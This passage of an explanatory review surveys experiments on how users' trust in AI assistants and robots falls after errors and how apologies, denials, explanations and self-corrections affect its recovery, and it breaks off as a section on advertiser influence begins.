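The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Participants bet money on their own judgment of each answer, so someone sure that the system was wrong could bet the full 10 cents against it. A low bet shows uncertainty about how to interpret the system, which is related to distrust but not the same. This may help explain why bets fell less after nine bad answers than after five. The game also lasted under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues note that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect.

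### Paying to use a tool that fails

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested 577 American adults with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, which is closer to how people use AI now. In the first phase, each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, depending on the group. The failures came on the simplest diagrams for half of the groups and on the most complex for the other half.

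In the second phase, participants could pay to use the tool themselves. They saw a sketch of a diagram and bid the most they would pay to have the tool try to draw it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer then picked a random price. If the price was no higher than their bid, they paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. Otherwise they kept their money and got no chance at the reward.

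Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, and it is designed to make honest bidding the best strategy. Suppose a participant thinks the tool has an even chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 25 cents. If they bid 35 cents, they may have to pay 33 for something they value at 25. If they bid 15 cents and the price turns out to be 20, they miss a bargain. Bidding exactly 25 avoids both mistakes.

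The next table compares the average bids with a simple benchmark, the 50-cent reward multiplied by the tool's success rate in the first phase.

| Errors in ten tasks | Success rate | Reward × success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | 70% | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | 50% | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Bids fell significantly at each step, but by only 6 cents from the first row to the last, while the benchmark falls by 20. By that measure, people reacted too weakly to the additional errors. They undervalued a tool that worked nine times in ten and bid about the right amount for one that worked half the time. But the benchmark is rough. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their own skill, and cautious people will bid less than a gamble is worth on average. Participants also saw none of their own results until the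 end.

The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Easy failures also did no disproportionate harm when there were several of them. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy failures to do more harm because AI systems have what researchers call a jagged frontier, meaning they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. A tool that draws a complex flowchart correctly but botches a simple diagram of three boxes in a row looks unpredictable, which should make it worth less.

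Ratings of how useful AI is fell significantly more after easy failures than after hard ones. Bids did not overall, but people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. One possible explanation is that people who follow AI already expect odd failures.

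The experiment also had no group that saw zero errors, so it measured only the effect on trust of going from one error to three or five. The first error could have reduced trust much more than any later one.

### Severe mistakes and late ones

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators or moderators of social media for teenagers. They reviewed 14 images labelled by an AI system and learned the correct label after each one. Some groups saw no errors, but most participants saw a single false alarm, which was either severe or minor and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

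| | No mistake | Mistake came first | Random position | Mistake came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| **Minor** | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

Minor mistakes had no visible effect on trust, whenever they occurred. A severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by about 0.6 points compared with the average of the two groups that saw no mistakes. Those two groups differed by 0.14, which gives an idea of how noisy the averages are. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

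The evidence that a severe mistake does more harm at the end than at the beginning is weaker. The averages point that way, but Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between severe first mistakes and severe last ones. When they left out the groups without mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant. Participants also gave their ratings after the final image, so those who saw a late mistake had no later successes to set against it. Some who saw an early mistake did revise their opinion, including one who went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

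Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are less forgiving in a military setting, but their test for a difference between the military and social media settings was not significant. A severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting, which was significant, and by 0.55 points in the social media setting, which was not. Those two results do not establish that the settings differ. With only about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, however, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

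To choose images of severe errors, the researchers asked other people which false alarms were serious. In an example they published, however, the feedback also told the participant that the mistake was "a very minor misclassification". If the real feedback included similar remarks, part of the effect of severity could have come from them, and users don't get such remarks in ordinary use.

### Users who have met fabricated answers

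Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, but they rely on memory. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* collected written answers from 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had personally encountered a hallucination, a false answer that sounds plausible. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

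The researchers conclude that users become selective rather than turning against the technology as a whole, and the answers about behaviour support this. Only a few people described using ChatGPT less or going back to a search engine, while 51% said they checked its output depending on the situation, 38% always did and 11% never did. A typical rule was to check whatever went into a university essay but not everyday facts. Still, almost a third of users reported a significant loss of trust, a substantial share that is easy to overlook in the overall conclusion.

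The percentages may be wrong in either direction. Some participants lost trust during the survey itself, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." But people who had given up on language models after a bad experience would have had little reason to answer. Participants also seem to have overstated how carefully they check answers. Some who said they verified everything admitted accepting summaries uncritically, and the paper cites an industry survey in which only 27% of German users verified what AI told them.

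### Sharp falls and gradual ones

Where the published figures allow it, the falls in trust below are converted to standard deviations so that they can be compared. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from one another. The conversions are approximate.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | No experience of the model, or having seen its errors | Confidence rating | 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations |
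| Dhuliawala and colleagues | No confidently wrong answers, or five | Bet | 7¢ to 5¢ |
| Anthis and colleagues | One error in ten, or five | Bid | 0.35 standard deviations |
| Freel and colleagues | No mistake, or one minor mistake | Trust rating | Less than 0.2, not significant |
| Freel and colleagues | No mistake, or one severe mistake at the end | Trust rating | 1 standard deviation |

The largest and smallest falls in trust both followed a single mistake, so the number of errors is a poor guide to how much trust a user will lose. Serious consequences and confident signals that turned out to be false both made an error more damaging to trust. Trust declined gradually when errors were ordinary and differed mainly in number, as with the diagrams.

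How far trust falls also depends on what people expected. The control groups in the 2015 studies had never seen the model, and one group expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, when it managed about six. Seeing it perform was bound to disappoint them. The people bidding for the diagram tool had all seen it fail at least once, so the experiment began after that first disappointment. Someone who has used an assistant for a year is probably more like these bidders, and may react less to the next mistake than a newcomer would.

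All four experiments also made errors impossible to miss. People can miss errors in everyday use, so the falls in trust in the table would overstate the damage from an assistant's errors as a whole.

Trust seems to fall sharply partly because of how researchers measured the response. A bid can fall by three cents, but participants in the 2015 studies had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus round, so a slight change of opinion could completely change their behaviour. They could also choose their own judgment over the model, and how appealing that was affected the outcome. In the second study, some participants had an easier target, earning their bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were no less confident in the model than the others, but they were more confident in themselves and bet on the model less often. Similarly, two users who lose equal trust in an assistant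 may behave differently if one can easily do the work alone and the other can't.

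## Why can one error outweigh many correct answers?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust builds slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake", an idea known as the asymmetry principle. Slovic was writing about nuclear power, but the principle would also explain why someone gives up on an assistant after one invented citation. Other possible reasons are that people expect machines to be perfect, think machines cannot learn from mistakes, or learn more from a rare error than from another correct answer.

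### Is bad news stronger than good news?

Slovic and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Eiser and White reanalysed the answers in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). On a scale from −7 to +7, people said bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 points on average and good news would raise it by 3.07. Slovic attributed this difference to people paying more attention to negative information and giving it more weight.

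The size of the gap depends on which statements the researchers chose. The bad news included falsified records and employees drunk on the job, while the good news included public tours and donations to local charities. Few people would expect a donation to affect trust as much as a falsified record would.

It also matters whether the news concerns one event or a general policy. In a small follow-up study that Eiser and White describe, a single bad event changed trust almost twice as much as a single good one (1.55 points against 0.83, on a scale from −3 to +3), while bad and good policies changed it about equally (1.68 and 1.69). Slovic had suggested that this is because failures tend to be definite incidents, while nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains. An assistant's errors can be definite incidents too, such as a wrong departure time that makes someone miss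 a train, whereas a correct time leads to an ordinary journey that doesn't stand out as an event.

Good news can sometimes affect trust more than bad news. When Eiser and White attributed good and bad news to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power, the good news had the larger effect. They argue that people accept news that fits their existing attitude and explain away news that doesn't. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found that bad news had more effect in a British survey about genetically modified food, but *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that initial trust mattered as well as the type of news.

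Even a disaster may change attitudes less than the principle suggests. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and again afterwards. Opposition rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones. Someone who likes an assistant may likewise dismiss its mistake as a fluke.

### What a rare error tells the user

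An error can outweigh many correct answers without any bias, because it carries more information. The figures in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a new user expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one. Another right answer raises their estimate to 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. A wrong answer lowers it to 9 ÷ 11, or about 82%. The error moves the estimate nine times as far, and the user needs nine right answers in a row to return to 90% (18 ÷ 20). This user gives every answer equal weight, but a right answer changes their estimate little because they already expected it.

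A user with more experience reacts less to the same error. If their belief is equivalent to having seen 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the error lowers their estimate of the assistant's accuracy only from 90% to about 89% (90 ÷ 101).

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a more flexible version of this model, in which successes and failures can have different weights. When the weights are equal, a failure changes trust more than a success does if the user expects the machine to be right more than half the time. The ratio of the failure's effect to the success's effect is the expected accuracy divided by the expected error rate, so a failure has 9 times the effect when the user expects 90% accuracy and about 2.3 times the effect when the user expects 70%.

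In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an automated aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it, even though it failed in 12 of 40 trials. This difference alone doesn't show that people are biased. Someone who counted fairly and knew the aid's success rate would also react 2.3 times as strongly to a failure as to a success, because successes were 2.3 times as common. Better evidence that people did more than count is that a failure lowered trust more when the final outcome was also bad.

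An error can do much more damage if the user suspects that the assistant might be generally unreliable. Suppose they are 90% sure that it is a reliable type that errs in 1% of answers, and think there is a 10% chance that it is an unreliable type that errs in 20%. After one error:

chance that it is reliable = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

The fall is large because an unreliable assistant is 20 times as likely to make an error as a reliable one. A right answer is only weak evidence of reliability, since even an unreliable assistant gives one 80% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is reliable by only 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.24, so the user needs 15 in a row to be more than 90% sure again. The same arithmetic applies to motives if the two types are an honest assistant and a self-interested one.

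Some evidence suggests that people adjust their trust according to how informative an answer is. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a mathematical model to how people adjusted their trust in AI systems that stated their confidence. When the AI was overconfident, people adjusted their general level of trust faster after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29, where 0 means no adjustment). In another condition, where right answers were more informative, the pattern reversed (0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones), which a general bias towards bad news would not explain.

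However, people seem to adjust their trust less than the evidence warrants. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten trials of each task, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated the chance that the assistant would be right on the next trial. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. This result combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so people may still have adjusted more fully after errors than after successes.

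### Expecting perfection

The perfect automation schema is the belief that machines don't make mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) started from the observation that people often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. The schema could explain both, because someone who expects perfection may rely on a machine heavily until it fails and too little afterwards.

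In its extreme form, this belief is that a reliable assistant never errs. If the user in the last example believed this, rather than that a reliable assistant errs 1% of the time, one error would cut the user's confidence that this assistant is reliable from 90% to zero, and no number of correct answers could raise it again.

High expectations alone may not make one error outweigh many correct answers. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, measured high expectations separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In two studies, people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with higher expectations did not. This makes sense because someone who expects 99% accuracy still expects an occasional mistake.

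Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people to estimate the chance that a 2023 version of ChatGPT had solved various school mathematics problems. Participants answered 100% in 43% of cases, while another group, estimating for a randomly chosen person, did so in 14%. But only 3% of participants gave ChatGPT 100% on every problem, so most people seem to expect perfection on certain tasks rather than on all of them. Their average estimate, 80%, was close to ChatGPT's true score of 82%.

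Other experiments raise doubts about whether people hold machines to a special standard. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) found more trust in human support than in AI across three experiments, on loans, X-rays and industrial processes. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues told participants in a simulated X-ray task that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most and the novice least, and after errors they forgave all three equally. If people expected perfection only from machines, they should have forgiven the AI least.

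### Do people think machines cannot learn?

An error may also seem more serious if people expect the machine to repeat it. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants rated humans as better than the statistical model at learning from mistakes. This belief is partly correct for AI assistants, because correcting an assistant in one conversation usually doesn't change the underlying model, although the company may later release a better one.

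The belief that a machine never changes could explain why people don't expect an assistant to improve, but it cannot by itself explain why they would give one error more weight than many correct answers. If a machine never changes, its past successes are as good a guide to its future as its past errors, so a long record of right answers should count for more than it would with a person.

### How a small loss of trust can change behaviour

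A user who weighs costs and benefits will check an answer when:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would cost $50 and checking takes $7 worth of time (these figures are also invented). Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 14%. The new user, who expects 90% accuracy, stands to lose $5 on average, so they don't check. After one error they expect 82% accuracy and an average loss of about $9, so they start checking every answer. The experienced user's estimate falls only to 89%, for an average loss of about $5.45, so they still don't check.

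An abrupt change in behaviour therefore does not prove that trust has collapsed. The new user will also stop checking after four right answers, when their estimate reaches 87%, although their trust has not fully recovered. The same error would not have changed the behaviour of someone with $1,000 to lose, who would have been checking from the start, or of someone with $5 to lose, who would never spend $7 on a check.

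A user who stops using an assistant after an error gets no more evidence of its accuracy, so their low opinion may persist even if the error was bad luck. Continuing to use it and checking its answers would show them how accurate it is and let them correct an overreaction.

### How far an error spreads to other tasks

An assistant that gets a date wrong may still be good at translation, so users have to decide how much to infer from the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people make this judgment. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

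For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then trained a model to predict when they would. It predicted a change 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures don't measure the size of the change. In one example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour was likely to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a right answer was not.

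Dreyfuss and Raux explain this pattern by suggesting that people judge an AI as they would a student, assuming that it has some overall level of ability and that problems hard for humans are also hard for it. When it fails an easy problem, they infer that its ability is low and expect it to do poorly on everything else. Their results imply that a failure on a typical easy problem lowered people's estimates of its performance on another problem by about five percentage points more than a failure on a typical hard one. This inference would be sound for a student but not for the ChatGPT of 2023, which failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

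Parents reacted similarly to mistakes by Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. Researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its wrong answers, which other parents had rated as equally useless. Some were misunderstandings that a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. Others were stranger, like recommending baby food. The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance 80% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

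In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, failures on easy tasks didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. The researchers suggest people can accept an odd pattern of abilities if they can see it clearly. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, for example, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. Participants may have spotted the pattern in the diagram tool's failures, whereas parents had no such pattern to learn from Dewey's strange answers.

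Beliefs also carry over when people switch tasks. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, when participants finished one task believing the assistant was 10 points more accurate, they began the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. At that rate, the new user's fall from 90% to 82% would lower their expectations on an unrelated task by about 3 points. Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since one system performed all three tasks and people could reasonably infer something about its overall quality from its performance on one.

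People may generalize too far from one error. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. An error may also reduce trust in other products. According to Biswas and colleagues, Richardson and colleagues found a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who saw one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

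### When a sharp fall is reasonable

A large loss of trust after one error can be justified when the user has little other evidence of the assistant's reliability, or when the error suggests a wider problem. A made-up quotation in a summary gives a reader reason to doubt every other quotation, whereas a typo is little reason to doubt the rest of the summary.

Another reason to react strongly to an error is that the user may have missed others. If a user catches only half of an assistant's errors, each one they catch suggests that they counted about one other wrong answer as right. A sharp drop in trust may then bring their estimate of the assistant's accuracy closer to the truth.

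Caution is also more valuable when mistakes do more harm. Vafa and colleagues used their model of people's expectations to simulate users who saw one answer from a language model and then decided whether to rely on it for another question. Of eight language models, GPT-4 did best when users needed to be only 50% sure that it would be right. It did worst, by a small margin, when they needed to be 99% sure, because its right answers led them to expect success where it failed. These models are now old, but the same problem could affect any assistant that impresses people and still makes mistakes they don't anticipate.

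However, a sharp fall in trust is a mistake when the user ignores a long record of checked answers, or abandons the assistant for tasks where the error isn't evidence of unreliability. It is also a mistake to compare the assistant with perfection instead of the available alternative. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that automated aids can become worse than no aid when their reliability falls below roughly 70–75%. This threshold depends on the task and on how well the person would do alone. A user who would get 60% of answers right without help still does better with an assistant they now expect to be right 82% of the time.

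## What restores trust after an error?

Trust repair is an attempt, after a breach, to make someone think better of the trusted party and be more willing to depend on it. Esterwood and Robert (2022), who study robots, list four common strategies: apologizing, which means admitting responsibility and expressing regret; denying responsibility; explaining the cause of the mistake; and promising to do better. A system can also correct the mistake, compensate the user or perform better afterwards.

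Apologies often have several parts. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible ones: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. If an assistant replies "Sorry, I misread the date, and here is the corrected table", any trust it regains could be due to the table rather than the "sorry".

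### Apologise or deny?

The best response may depend on whether the breach looks like incompetence (an ability violation) or dishonesty (an integrity violation). In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a tax accountant. In a filmed interview, a recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

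Participants rated her on seven-point scales. The first two columns come from a separate group of 71 students, who rated her before and after the accusation but did not hear her response.

| Accusation and rating | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: competence | 5.64 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 4.46 |
| Ignorance: integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
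| Ignorance: willingness to hire | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Cheating: competence | 5.57 | 3.68 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Cheating: integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Cheating: willingness to hire | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Denial worked much better than apology when the applicant was accused of cheating. Apology worked better when she was accused of ignorance, but mainly by making her seem honest. It made her seem hardly more competent than denial did, and the difference in willingness to hire her was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for denying dishonesty than for apologising for incompetence.

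Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by what people infer from a single act. People believe that competent workers sometimes make mistakes but honest ones never cheat, so they take an admission of cheating as proof of dishonesty. They also believe that one impressive success proves ability. This second belief doesn't fit AI assistants well, because even an unreliable one gets most ordinary questions right.

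Denial is also risky because the accusation may later be upheld. In a second experiment, 444 students read an official ruling on the accusation after watching the interview. If the ruling found that the applicant had cheated, willingness to hire her averaged 2.82 after a denial and 4.07 after an apology. If it cleared her, the figures were 5.67 and 4.38. An assistant that denies a factual error is likely to be caught, because the user can reread the conversation. A company accused of secretly steering users towards a product may find denial more tempting, because a motive is harder to prove. Fuoli et al. note that crisis-communication researchers have generally recommended that companies apologise, while experiments on trust between people favour denial when someone is accused of deliberate abuse for personal gain.

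Denial may work less well for machines than for people. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that a robot's denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, whether the robot had failed in competence or integrity, though discomfort isn't the same as distrust. The broader finding that deliberate breaches are harder to repair does seem to apply to machines. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining a breach as an error restored people's views of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining it as a choice restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

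### Recovery after one wrong answer

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) examined how trust recovers after a language model makes an error. In the study, conducted for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, 68 people saw a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. After each answer, they rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model. Each person also received one of three aids: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control.

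Trust fell immediately after the error and then recovered along a similar logarithmic curve in all three groups. On such a curve, trust rises by the same amount each time the number of right answers doubles, so going from one right answer to two restores as much trust as going from eight to 16.

Trust also recovered far more slowly than the ratings of reliability. This is partly expected, because participants rated the reliability of one answer at a time, while their trust in the model could reflect its whole record. But they expressed lasting distrust despite the later right answers, which suggests that some of them did more than tally right and wrong answers. The new user in the earlier example, who weighed every answer equally, would have recovered fully from an error on the third question after 11 right answers. Bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game were also slow to recover.

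The three aids may still have helped. Everyone received one, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without any. With about 23 people per group, it could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Martell and colleagues warn that early errors "may irrevocably damage" users' trust calibration, but 17 more answers are too few to establish this. A logarithmic curve also keeps rising, however slowly.

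An explanation may work better when it gives a good reason for a particular action. In Webb, Huang and colleagues' *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to below 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had returned to 7.89 among those told about the evacuation, but only to 6.21 among the others. The robot had a good reason for refusing, whereas an assistant that gets a trivia question wrong usually has no good reason to give.

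### Who corrects the mistake

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared corrections from the chatbot that made an error with corrections from other sources. In the study, 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. After some small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. They rated Drew on seven-point scales, and the researchers measured how much their belief in the false claim had fallen.

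| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but participants trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. Some took this as a sign of honesty or of an ability to learn.

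Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because participants rated Drew only after the correction and no group used an error-free version of Drew. Self-correction may have restored lost trust, prevented a loss or limited one. It also let Drew present evidence and discuss it with the participant, so the higher ratings may partly reflect this display of knowledge. The main statistical tests appear to cover only 102 of the 120 participants.

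The researchers also asked whether a social connection with the chatbot made its correction more effective. When Drew corrected itself, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the web page. But the researchers did not assign how close participants felt to Drew, so those who disclosed more may have been more engaged in the conversation. The result also concerns how far people accepted the correction, not how much they trusted Drew afterwards.

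Friendliness could make an error look worse when someone else exposed it. One participant who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". This participant saw the false nutrition claim as an integrity violation, although it appeared to be an ability violation.

### What users want from an apology

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the mistake's effect on the user. The 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave a fictional user the wrong time for a reservation, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching because the user was a woman. For each mistake, participants chose between apologies shown in pairs.

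Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and the preference was clear for the wrong reservation time. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathic apologies, and some thought blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also said they would be less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after an invented citation or a biased suggestion than after a wrong reservation time.

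These preferences don't show which apology restores trust. Participants were judging somebody else's conversation, every apology came with a successful correction, and Alice was always satisfied at the end. An unpopular apology can also be useful. The explanatory apology for the invented citation said the chatbot generated answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. A reader who took this seriously would start checking the chatbot's other citations. Some participants who rejected explanatory apologies said the explanation made the chatbot less credible, which may have been the right conclusion.

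### When mistakes recur

A second error makes the first apology look insincere. *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore! (2023)*, an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored its trustworthiness after the third mistake.

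*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes a related experiment in which 400 people, split into five groups, checked boxes that a robot picked in a virtual warehouse. For four of the groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts. After each mistake it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to get the next one right or stayed silent, depending on the group. The fifth group saw no mistakes.

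Participants who had rated the robot beforehand as more capable of having feelings responded better to its apologies. For each extra point in that rating, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, 0.15 after silence and about zero after a promise. The figure for denials was 0.32, but this was not significantly different from silence.

This experiment found no clear sign that words became less effective between the first mistake and the third. Esterwood and Robert report that apologies and denials kept working among people who thought the robot had feelings. The evidence that repetition weakens an apology is therefore mixed. It is easier to see why a promise would fail, since the next mistake breaks it. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve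 and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

A meta-analysis of 22 robot experiments with 3,763 participants found that trying to repair trust helped only slightly overall, though apologies and explanations worked best (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood, the meta-analysis's lead author, called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Some individual experiments are more encouraging. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that justifications, promises and denials all worked for a robot. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation was the most effective response to repeated breaches, perhaps because it gives people something whether or not the robot improves.

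### From robots to chatbots

The robot results are probably a better guide to how much words can achieve in general than to which words an assistant should use. The warehouse robot had one simple task, and participants could see at once whether it had picked the right box. Users may not notice an assistant's next mistake, so its apology may seem to have worked. Hindi also quotes Esterwood as saying that having a physical body "really changes things", although his warehouse robot existed only on a screen.

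Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve puzzles with a physical robot that failed three times. Repeating the same failure did less damage than failing in three different ways, and the robot made a better impression when it acknowledged its failures. People may find it easier to adapt to a fault they can predict. This may put AI assistants at a disadvantage, because they make many kinds of mistakes. The same assistant might misread a table, invent a citation and then get a calculation wrong.

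Ashktorab and colleagues found that participants who attributed less agency to chatbots, including less understanding of how others feel, were more likely to prefer empathic apologies. About two thirds of the comments they collected on whether chatbots have human-like minds stressed that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions or consciousness. The preference for empathic apologies suggests that some people value considerate wording even when they don't think there are any feelings behind it, but preferring an apology doesn't necessarily mean trusting the chatbot again.

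### Repair without improvement

Restoring trust can do harm if the assistant is no more accurate than before. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a user who has just caught an error starts checking every second answer. They would find about ten errors in the next 100 answers. If a graceful apology persuades them to check only one answer in ten, they would find about two and accept eight more wrong answers. Esterwood and Robert themselves warn that if a robot repairs trust effectively but cannot do better, people will trust it when they shouldn't.

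In their own experiment, the robot picked three wrong boxes in ten whether it apologised, denied, promised or stayed silent, so any extra trust it gained by speaking did not reflect greater reliability. Sen and Lee's participants may have been misled in a similar way. One said Drew's correction showed that it "learns and updates his sources", but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction.

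This objection doesn't apply to every repair. A user who abandons an assistant after one unlucky error may be relying on it too little, and an apology that brings them back could improve their decisions. An assistant that regularly finds and corrects its own mistakes is safer to use than one that doesn't, so it deserves more trust. An explanation can help by showing where further errors are likely, even if this makes the user trust some answers less. But an apology that appears whenever a user complains gives the user almost no information about whether the next answer will be right.

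Demonstrating improvement avoids the objection because trust rises along with reliability. It may also be more persuasive than words alone. In research on robots cited by Sen and Lee, showing that the system had improved raised trust above its original level, while words alone failed to do so after repeated breaches. But an assistant's improvement may be hard to demonstrate. The trivia players could apparently tell that the later answers were right, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar medicine may be unable to tell whether a new version is more accurate or only more convincing.

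## Do advertisers and owners influence what assistants say?

An assistant may recommend a product because somebody paid for the recommendation, or for other reasons. Suppose a user asks which running shoes suit flat feet. A shop might pay for a box marked "Sponsored" below the answer, but this labelled ad need not change the answer.

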